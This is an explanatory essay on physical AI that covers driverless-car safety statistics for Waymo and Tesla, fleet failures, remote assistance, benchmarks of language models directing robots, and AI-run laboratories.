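Companies make driving a narrower problem by limiting where and when a car may drive itself. These limits, called the car's operational design domain, can specify area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. A car at "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation needs no human driver inside its domain, but it can't be relied on to drive itself outside it.

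Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs the best-documented driverless taxi service. From 2021 to 2024 the service did not cover freeways. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that 22% of human drivers' crashes in the areas they studied happened on such roads. The cities in Waymo's published record also get hardly any snow.

A limited domain removes some situations and lets engineers prepare for many of the rest, for example by mapping every junction in advance. This only partly restores the closed, unchanging set of situations that AlphaZero had in chess, because a boundary on a map can exclude mountain passes but not power cuts. A company can also shrink the domain when something goes wrong. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites, according to the Arizona news article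 *Data*.

A fleet's safety record applies most directly to the conditions the fleet has driven in. Insurers therefore have to decide how much a good record in Phoenix should lower the price of cover in a city with different roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem.

### How many miles without a death

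Fatal crashes are rare even for human drivers, so a short record without one proves little. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^{−pn}

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^{−pn} to 0.05 gives

p = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n

RAND, an American research organisation, counted 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. If one death occurs, it would need to drive about 435 million miles.

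Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate. It criticises that estimate, and similar ones from Volvo and Mobileye, for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in RAND's figures, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches that rate. But the calculation assumes that the car's injury rate stays the same, and companies keep changing their software, so any long record includes miles driven by versions no longer in use.

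### How often something new turns up

The 3/n rule concerns one kind of event, whereas a closed set is one in which new kinds stop appearing. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, measures this directly. If a log contains n events, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

P(next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁/n

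Suppose a company logs 10,000 stops caused by something its cars' software couldn't handle, and 150 kinds of cause, such as a loose horse, appear only once. The estimated chance that the next such stop will have a new kind of cause is 1.5%. If each logged stop is treated in turn as the last, it counts as new only when no other stop in the log had the same kind of cause, which is true of 150 out of 10,000.

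If there were only 200 kinds of event, all equally common, each would have turned up about 50 times after 10,000 events, and the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind would be practically zero. With a long tail of rare kinds, that chance falls slowly. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the chance after n events is about 0.69/√n. This is 0.7% after 10,000 events and 0.07% after a million, so a hundred times as much experience reduces the chance only tenfold.

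Reports of strange failures can therefore become more frequent as a company grows, even while its cars improve. If its fleet and its total driving experience both grow a hundredfold, each car meets new kinds of event a tenth as often, but the fleet meets ten times as many a day.

The estimate depends on how narrowly each type of event is defined, since every traffic jam is unique in some detail. It also assumes that events occur independently and that the world stays the same. A citywide power cut violates the first assumption, and a new type of scooter violates the second.

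Almost all crashes fit a fixed list of types based on what hits what. Waymo uses 11 groups, and only three of roughly 180 crashes in which someone was hurt fell into the catch-all group. The causes of crashes vary far more than the types do. But a car can respond to a mattress, a fallen branch and a carnival float in much the same way, by slowing down and avoiding them. It doesn't need a separate skill for every kind of obstacle, so it can often drive safely past things it has never encountered.

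### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety page compares their crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers in the same five areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
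| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The top row rests on about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

The two sets of records are hard to compare because American regulators require driverless car companies to report even minor contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and adjusts the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

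Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's crash record. They read descriptions of hundreds of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that 78% of the crashes in their final sample would not have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

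The size of the reduction depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the adjustment for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busiest streets, whereas theirs covers the wider urban area. Waymo's cars did much better than both benchmarks, with 90% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's own and, in the earlier period, 76% fewer than that of Teoh and colleagues.

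The remaining crashes are also similar in the two comparisons. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. But it counts 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 48% fewer than expected. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. Other operators release little or no mileage data, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types across all operators. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

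Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the figures mostly show that automatic braking works. A study of insurance claims partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. However, Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

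Empty cars are another complication. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so no one inside the car can be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in empty cars too and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

There is still too little data to compare Waymo's death rate reliably with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Waymo's cars have since been in at least one, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was struck and killed by another car. Waymo says it hasn't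 driven far enough to report a separate death rate. Instead, it has rerun fatal crashes between human drivers in simulation. It says its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo has a good claim to have mastered avoiding injuries on the city streets it serves, judged against an average driver. Its record does not cover snow or freeways, and an alert, sober driver would be a harder standard to meet.

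### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, with employees in the cars to monitor them. In February 2026 the website Electrek estimated from about 800,000 miles of driving that these cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do, according to Fortune (2026). But the crashes it counted included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour. If 78% of them were too minor for most people to report, as in the IIHS sample, the rate for the rest would be about one every 260,000 miles, close to the human figure. The monitors may have prevented other crashes, though.

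Tesla then began driving without monitors. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim from July. Even if "notable" covered every injury, the claim would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for Austin, people would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29% of the time.

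By mid-October the total had reached 3.11 million miles, still with no injuries or airbag deployments. The Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) reports Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have caused nine injuries and four airbag deployments over the same distance. If the airbag estimate is right, cars only as safe as human drivers would have had no deployments about 2% of the time, so this is the first real evidence that Tesla's driverless cars are safer than human drivers on the streets they use.

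Those streets are mostly slow. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, the median speed before a reported robotaxi crash was 1 mile an hour, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Unless the human drivers in Tesla's comparison kept to similar streets, part of the difference comes from the roads. Tesla's faster driving is harder to judge. In September 2026, four Cybercabs, the company's purpose-built robotaxis, crashed with test drivers on board, one at 53 miles an hour on a highway. Tesla withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

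### Three failures in traffic

A driverless car usually stops when it encounters a situation it can't handle, and a stopped car rarely injures anyone. One of the worst failures so far happened because a car moved again after stopping. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise changed its software so that its cars would stay stopped after a collision like this one, but regulators had already withdrawn its permit, and the company never recovered.

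Waymo's best-known failure came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that so many cars requested confirmation at once that the answers came late and cars sat in the junctions with their hazard lights on. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes a text message in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

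Waymo suspended the service that evening. It later said that its confirmation rules dated from its early days, and that it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

That repair addressed only blackouts, and other events can also strand many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, though nobody was hurt. In November, several more stalled when the city's streets flooded, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

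Human drivers also get stuck in floods and jams, but they don't all make the same decisions. The cars in a self-driving fleet run nearly the same software, so a weakness that would affect one human driver in a hundred can stop a hundred cars at once. Crash rates per mile barely reflect this kind of failure.

Self-driving cars have also mishandled school buses, which are common. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign. By early December 2025, the Austin school district had counted 19 times that a Waymo car drove past one since the school year began. Waymo updated the software on more than 3,000 cars and filed a recall, but the district kept recording violations, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. The rule is written down and the situation occurs every school day, so the long tail of rare events can't explain this failure. Crash counts are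 also a poor way to detect it, because a car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it.

### What remote staff do

When a Waymo car meets something uncommon, it can send a query, such as whether a lane is closed, to a person the company calls a fleet response agent. The agent answers, and the car goes on driving itself. This is called remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance. The IIHS researchers complain that the federal crash database doesn't distinguish between the two.

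The difference matters in judging how much the machine has mastered. A car that asks for advice still controls its own movements and can wait for an answer, whereas a remotely driven car depends on a person at every moment. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts five recent crash reports in which remote operators had intervened and questions whether the company's cars operate at Level 4.

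Remote assistance is cheap only while few cars need it. Suppose each of 800 cars requests help once every two hours, and an agent takes 30 seconds to respond. About three agents will be busy at any moment. If a blackout makes every car request help once every five minutes, the company needs 80 agents. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup staff for such emergencies. A company could instead make its cars request help less often, as Waymo chose to do, but this gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes.

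### Forecasts and what happened

People have been wrong about driverless cars in both directions.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine rules that could replace a driver turning left across traffic | Google started its self-driving project in 2009 |
| 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
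| 2019 | Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's service opened in 2025 with monitors in the cars |

Levy and Murnane had in mind rules that programmers would write by hand, which systems that learn from data turned out not to need. The optimists seem to have underestimated how long it would take to get from a car that drives well on most days to one that needs nobody on board to take over. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles with safety drivers. The project took another ten years to offer the public rides without them, and then only in one area.

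Waymo's driverless service then grew quickly, from 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Its total across all cities rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, so more than a third of those miles were driven in the first half of 2026. This growth had barely begun when, in 2024, Samothrakis and colleagues cited slow progress in self-driving cars as evidence against statistical learning.

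### From streets to kitchens

Several of these methods could also work for household robots. A company could limit its robot to an operational design domain, perhaps the ground floor only, with no knives and no small children in the room. The robot could request help from a remote agent with an unfamiliar appliance, and the company could send a fix for one robot's mistake to all the others overnight. Stopping is also safer in a kitchen than at a junction, unless the robot is holding something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil.

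Evidence about minor accidents would come quickly. A robot that clears ten items after each of three meals a day handles 3,000 items in 100 days. If it broke none of them, the 3/n rule would put its breakage rate below one in 1,000. Showing that serious harm is rare would take much longer. To show fewer than one severe injury per million hours, 1,000 robots would have to work eight hours a day for about a year without causing any.

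Other advantages of driving don't carry over to household robots. One map of a street serves every car that uses it and stays accurate for months, while each home needs its own map, which goes out of date as people move the chairs every day. A car has one body and few outputs, mainly steering and speed. It also has one task, to reach an address without hitting anything, and its sensors can detect most failures. A household robot has to touch things on purpose, with just the right force, in hundreds of different tasks. Traffic law sets which side of the road to drive on and who goes first, and most other drivers obey it, but homes have no similar code for matters such as whether a jigsaw belongs on the table.

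Robots may also face difficulties in a different order than self-driving cars did. Google's cars could handle ordinary traffic long before rare events became the main obstacle to removing the driver. Robot policies still often fail at ordinary jobs when the objects or lighting change, so for now, making most of them reliable in common situations would help more than preparing them for rare ones.

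## Planning long physical tasks and doing experiments

A robot that performs each step of a job reliably can still fail most of the time if the job is long enough. Clearing a breakfast table might take 50 steps, such as grasping a cup, opening the dishwasher and setting the cup in the rack. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the job, the robot finishes n steps with probability p^n. It therefore finishes a 50-step job 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 8% of the time if each step is 95% reliable.

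Now suppose the robot can retry a failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, both attempts fail only 0.05², or 0.25%, of the time, so the robot finishes all 50 steps 88% of the time. To do as well without retries, it would have to cut its failure rate from one step in 20 to one in 400.

A retry helps only if the robot notices that it has failed. If it notices a share d of its failures, each step succeeds with probability

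p + (1 − p) · d · p

| Share of failures noticed | Chance of finishing 50 steps at 95% each |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Half | 26% |
| 90% | 70% |
| All | 88% |

Detecting and repairing errors therefore matters as much as skill. The policies in RoboDojo that pushed a key forward without lining it up were in the top row of this table, at least for that step. The bottom row is optimistic even for a robot that notices every error, because the robot can't retry a step after breaking the glass, and if it misjudged the edge of a glass the first time, it may well do so again.

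### How a language model directs a robot

Language models can already check their own work in software, so developers have begun to use them to control robots. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems, in which a model reasons about an instruction, acts through a robot, corrects errors and changes its approach as it goes.

Suppose the family asks the robot to clear the table. The model looks at the camera images and writes a plan, which might start with moving the cups because they stand in front of the plates. It then calls a skill, which may be ordinary control software that moves the gripper to a given position or a learned policy that receives an instruction such as "pick up the blue cup". Afterwards, the model checks new images to see whether the cup is in the gripper. If it is, the model goes on to the next step. If not, it can try again, approach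 from another side, or make a new plan if the cup has rolled behind the cereal box.

A language model can select which cup a robot should pick up, but a faster system has to control the hand. In one set of robot tests, GPT-6 Astra took 11 seconds on average to respond, while π0.5 needed 0.08 seconds to produce its next movements.

Astra does well when it only has to answer questions about physical scenes. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), DeepCybo's report on its own model, gives Astra an average score of 73.3 out of 100 on 28 benchmarks of spatial understanding, planning and pointing to the right part of an object. That model, which has only eight billion parameters, scored 72.5.

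Those scores are a poor guide to how well a model can act. Qin and colleagues report that Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. Human operators averaged 76%. Without any training on those tasks, Astra still beat the policies that had been trained on them, including π0.5 at 6.9% and the newer DM0.5 at 19.3%.

### Three benchmarks that separate reasoning from action

A low score on a robot task can mean that the model chose the wrong action or that the robot carried out the right action badly. Three benchmarks from late 2026 are meant to distinguish these causes. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, which tests memory and physical skill separately and then together. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles and household tasks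 in which early moves limit later ones. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests robots on running a home without a list of jobs.

| | Mind2Act World | Embodied Playground | RobotAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 tabletop tasks for two arms | 100 tasks selected from 410 | 26 household tasks with variants, and 4 open-ended scenarios |
| Systems | 3 general models, 6 trained policies | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 trained policies, 7 systems directed by general models |
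| Best result | 52.7% on memory, 39.0% on action, 12.0% on both together | 29.2% on the first attempt | 48.5 out of 100 on separate abilities, 15.4 in the scenarios |
| Human score | None, though a script completes every task | None in the main results | None in the main results |
| Main cause of failure | Physical execution | Unclear, because many rules were undisclosed | Execution errors that leave the robot stuck on one job |

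None of the three includes human scores, so they can't show how far these systems are from mastery. The script in Mind2Act World shows that the simulated robot's body is capable of the tasks. But the script has access to the exact position of everything, which makes the tasks much easier than they would be for a person looking through the robot's cameras.

### Remembering, acting and doing both

The memory tasks in Mind2Act World, such as finding matching cards or learning what unlabelled buttons do, require only simple movements. In the action tasks, such as catching objects on a conveyor or carrying loose balls on a tray, the instructions are explicit but the movements are difficult. One combined task is to add ingredients to a pot in an order the robot has to remember, then turn the heat down within two seconds of the pot reaching 80 °C.

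Astra scored highest on all three groups. If a combined task needed just one independent success of each kind, Astra's scores on the other two groups would imply a success rate of 0.527 × 0.390, or about 21%. Its actual rate was 12.0%. The gap may come from the length of the combined tasks rather than from any special difficulty in combining the two abilities. Their scripted demonstrations last 100 seconds on average, compared with 59 for memory tasks and 24 for action tasks, so more steps can go wrong. Astra's success on combined tasks fell from 26% at the easiest level to 3% at the hardest, where there are more orders to fill or shapes to place. Huang and colleagues accept that their comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of combining the abilities.

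In 55.3% of Astra's failures, the first error it did not recover from was in physical execution, most often a missed or lost grasp. All 30 attempts at carrying the tray failed while the robot was lifting it. The software that moves the arms completes each planned movement before Astra receives another picture, so the robot cannot adjust if a ball starts to roll during the movement.

Astra itself ended 460 of its 900 attempts, and had completed the task in only one of them. The other 459 make up 78% of its failures. It often stopped after the motion software rejected the positions it requested, and in 264 cases it had used no more than 100 of its 150 permitted decisions. In terms of the arithmetic above, Astra seems to have detected that something was wrong but failed to find a repair.

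The trained policies had different weaknesses. None succeeded on more than 5.4% of memory tasks, but X-VLA folded a cloth in 64% of attempts, while Astra never did. In 271 of 300 attempts at the cooking task, a world action model called InternW0 turned on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. It performed a movement it had learned in training, but didn't check whether the previous step was complete.

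Astra also had the advantage that the simulation stops while a model is thinking, which a real kitchen would not do. It pressed a button in response to a light in 90% of attempts. The hardest level requires the press within 2.6 seconds, but Astra's responses on action tasks took 9.2 seconds on average. Each attempt took an average of 22 minutes of real time and cost about $25, or about $73 per success.

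Memory also failed when the robot had to track moving objects. Astra got past hidden hazards every time, but neither it nor any other system ever kept track of a part hidden under one of several covers as the covers changed places. Astra could look up old pictures, but they didn't show where the cover had moved to. A home robot would have the same problem if a family rearranged its cupboards.

### Whether a second attempt helps

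Embodied Playground includes the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle, so if a robot fails, the problem is probably in moving the rings. Other tasks involve Rubik's cubes, interlocking wooden puzzles, aiming a launcher at targets, and tidying or preparing a home. The models wrote programs to control the robots. Astra could read selected facts, such as object positions, from the simulator, so it did not have to work out where things were from images.

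It still succeeded only 13.8% of the time on the first attempt and 19.9% within two. It reached 50% within two attempts on standard Tower of Hanoi boards, but only 9% with robot hands instead of simple grippers. It never solved a Rubik's cube. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the boards differed as well as the hands.

The published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are 29.2% and 35.9%. But the paper's own count of the trials Opus completed, averaged in the same way, gives 31.7% within two attempts. Opus did better than Astra on either figure.

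Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran each task under four slightly different conditions, such as different lighting or friction, for 400 cases in all. Astra succeeded in 64 on its first attempt. It then retried the other 336 and succeeded in 27, or 8%. If every case had been equally hard and the attempts independent, about 54 of the retries would have succeeded. The actual number was about half that because the remaining cases were mostly the hard ones. Each retry started from the beginning and the model had no memory of its first attempt, which is not quite how a household robot would retry a task.

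Only four of the 100 tasks went well on the first attempt in all four conditions. This count is a better measure of mastery than the average success rate, because a family would want the table cleared even when the light is poor.

The reasons for failure are unclear. Attempts at the wooden puzzles usually ended because of forbidden contact, and attempts at the cubes because a mechanism went outside its limits. But Chen and colleagues checked the 645 failed attempts that counted and found that 574 were affected by a rule or numerical limit that hadn't been fully disclosed. A model that doesn't know how hard it may press a piece can fail in a way that has little to do with its reasoning or skill.

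### Getting stuck on one job

RobotAgentBench tests a simulated two-armed, wheeled robot in 50 home layouts based on a real home. Its four scenarios are preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying up. The robot has to find out what needs doing. For example, it may have to work out which drink a guest would like, or take food from the refrigerator before heating it. Scores measure partial progress, not the share of jobs completed.

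The most useful comparison keeps the components the same and changes how they are combined. In the table, the learned policy is always InternVLA-A1.5 and the language model is always Astra.

| Arrangement | Average of five separate abilities | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| Language model instructs the policy | 26.4 | 9.1 |
| Language model controls the robot by writing code | 31.0 | 8.4 |
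| The same, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 42.3 | 10.8 |
| Language model chooses between code and the policy | 48.5 | 15.4 |

The best arrangement uses each part for what it does well. For example, code moves the gripper close to an object, and the learned policy then grasps it. Practice also helped, without any change to the language model. In early attempts, Astra ordered movements that the arm's joints could not make. Over the ten rounds, it rewrote its control functions to move the arm through intermediate positions.

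In the scenarios, the learned policy alone spent 88% of its time doing nothing useful. Astra with code made better plans, which were often appropriate, but it still wasted 34% of its time. Mao and colleagues describe it repeating a single job until time ran out. Besides retrying, a robot therefore has to recognise when to leave a stuck drawer and wash the cups instead. The combined system wasted 12% of its time.

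A planner's instructions can also be too detailed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave the learned policies short, simple instructions and improved their results more than Astra, which often specified which hand to use and how to grip the object. Mao and colleagues suggest that the policies follow short instructions better because they were trained on similar language, but they compared only ten episodes per planner.

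The scenarios were also difficult on a real robot. On a matched set of tasks, Astra's average score on the separate abilities fell from 34.2 in simulation to 31.9 in a real home, and its score in the scenarios from 8.7 to 6.0. If anything, the simulation seems to have made the robot look slightly better than it was.

The best general model varies across the three benchmarks. Astra easily beat Gemini on Mind2Act World, where Gemini gave up in 829 of 900 attempts. Gemini beat Astra on RobotAgentBench when both controlled the robot with code alone, and Opus beat Astra on Embodied Playground. As with ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can change the result a great deal, so these scores measure the model and its software together. On all three benchmarks, models fall well short of finishing long jobs, even when given tools, time and sometimes exact positions.

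### Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's case for engineered structure

Should engineers decide how the parts of a robot's mind fit together, or let one large network learn everything? Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue for structure in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025). They start from what a robot's maker wants, which is a policy π that does well on average over all the worlds w the robot might meet:

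Σ_w V(π, w) · P(w)

P(w) is the probability of a world w, and V(π, w) is how well the policy π does in it. A "world" here includes the layout of the house, the laws that govern it and what the owner wants. One could try to find π by training a single network on enough worlds. They object that the number of worlds grows too quickly, because the options for each feature multiply together. With 30 kinds of object, 20 kitchens and 10 places to put things, there are 6,000 combinations but only 60 things to learn about. A system that can learn those 60 things separately and combine them when necessary may need far less data.

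They therefore want separate modules for tasks such as recognising objects, remembering where they are, planning and moving. The robot should plan while it works, using a model of what its actions do, instead of having a solution to every problem built in at the factory. Knowing that dropped eggs break is useful for baking, tidying and packing a picnic, whereas a policy trained for one of these goals may be useless for the others. An owner could also teach the robot about a garlic press without making it forget how to use a tap.

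Planning takes time, so they would let the robot store solutions to common problems and reuse them in familiar situations. They also concede that learned policies have substantially outperformed more heavily engineered methods at walking and handling objects skillfully. Their claim is about the general system that would include such policies as parts.

The usual reply, which they associate with Richard Sutton, is that human designers build in mistaken assumptions. The tasks themselves can also make modules hard to separate. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give the example of putting away a box of sugar. The robot must not set anything down in front of the pantry door before opening it, and may have to rearrange a shelf to make room. A planner that left the objects' shapes to the movement module would produce plans that don't work. In such cases the 60 things are not fully independent, so the saving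 is smaller than the multiplication suggests.

RobotAgentBench gives some support to Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's view, since the setup with planning, checking and a choice of skills scored much higher than any learned policy alone. Mind2Act World also gave its language models ordinary software for planning arm movements. But Astra learned its planning rules in one large network, an approach Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez doubt will be enough by itself. The results support dividing the work between a planner and its tools more clearly than they support designing the planner by hand.

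### Laboratories that AI directs

Scientific experiments also require long sequences of physical steps, but a laboratory can be much more orderly than a kitchen. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. The model proposed recipes, machines mixed them and measured the yield, and the model used the results to propose more. After six rounds and about 36,000 different mixtures, it had found a recipe that cost 40% less than the best published one.

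This laboratory had several of the conditions that made games learnable. A recipe is a list of quantities, the yield is a number, and a machine can repeat the procedure thousands of times. The model also didn't have to find equipment in a cluttered room. People still loaded the machines, and the result covered only one protein, so it is stronger evidence that a language model can direct a well-organised search than that it can run a laboratory.

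An earlier example shows what happens when the score is unreliable. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders to make new materials. A-Lab used software to analyze X-ray patterns from each product and determine whether the attempt had worked. The researchers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The robots handled the materials well enough, but other chemists, led by Josh Leeman, examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and many of the products were versions of compounds that chemists already knew.

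People could also do the physical work while an AI instructs them. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of building a virus.

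The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the other group did. The difference was not statistically significant. Results were better on single tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could also be due to chance. People with AI tended to get somewhat further through the steps.

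The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because only about nine people completed the sequence, and a trial with so few successes could miss even a doubling of the success rate. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger. But better models may not remove all of the difficulty, because a beginner has to notice that the cells look unhealthy before asking a model why.

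### Whether thinking can replace experiments

MIRI's answer to the slowness of physical work was that a better mind would need fewer tests. One can see what this would take by writing the length of a project as

T = H/s + R · D

The length of a research project depends on how long the thinking takes, how many rounds of experiment have to follow one another, and how long each round lasts. Suppose a new battery material would take people four years of thought and 24 rounds of three months each, for ten years in all. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about three and a half hours, but the project would still take six years. If the machine also needed only six rounds, the project would take a year and a half.

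Speed of thought therefore soon stops mattering, and the dispute is about R and D. MIRI expects a very capable mind to reduce both, partly by favouring tiny machinery. Critics reply that new technology has always required repeated trial and correction, and that extra thinking helps less and less once missing data hold up a project. Defenders of MIRI's view can point out that humans developed technology when other animals had developed almost none, so more intelligence has brought a sudden gain at least once. But humans still needed thousands of years of trial and error to get from stone tools to batteries.

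AlphaFold is the best evidence that computation can replace experiments, but it had to learn from protein structures that biologists had already measured. It replaced further experiments of a kind that people had done many times, with results recorded in the same form. No comparable archive exists for how an entirely new drug affects people over five years, and finding out takes five years unless something measurable earlier predicts the result.

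Automation also makes it easier to run more experiments at once than to run more rounds of them. The Ginkgo laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at once, but the model needed one round's results before it could design the next. A larger laboratory could test more mixtures per round, but the proteins would not form any faster. Chaotic systems set another limit, because no amount of reasoning can predict their details far ahead.

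Both sides can therefore be right about different projects. A strong reasoner could greatly shorten work where the laws are known and the calculation is feasible, or where good records exist. Where a project depends on slow growth, wear or rare side effects, R · D has a minimum that intelligence alone can't remove. Estimates of that minimum for the technologies that worry MIRI are still guesses. MIRI's argument also depends on somebody carrying out the remaining experiments. Robots still drop trays and lose their grip, and they can't yet do this work without a laboratory arranged around them.

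### Forecasts for physical work

Many forecasts of AGI concern mainly mental work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median estimates, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could qualify without being able to clear a table. These dates therefore don't predict when AI could do the work of plumbers, cooks or surgeons, although AI that could do every mental job would probably speed up robotics.

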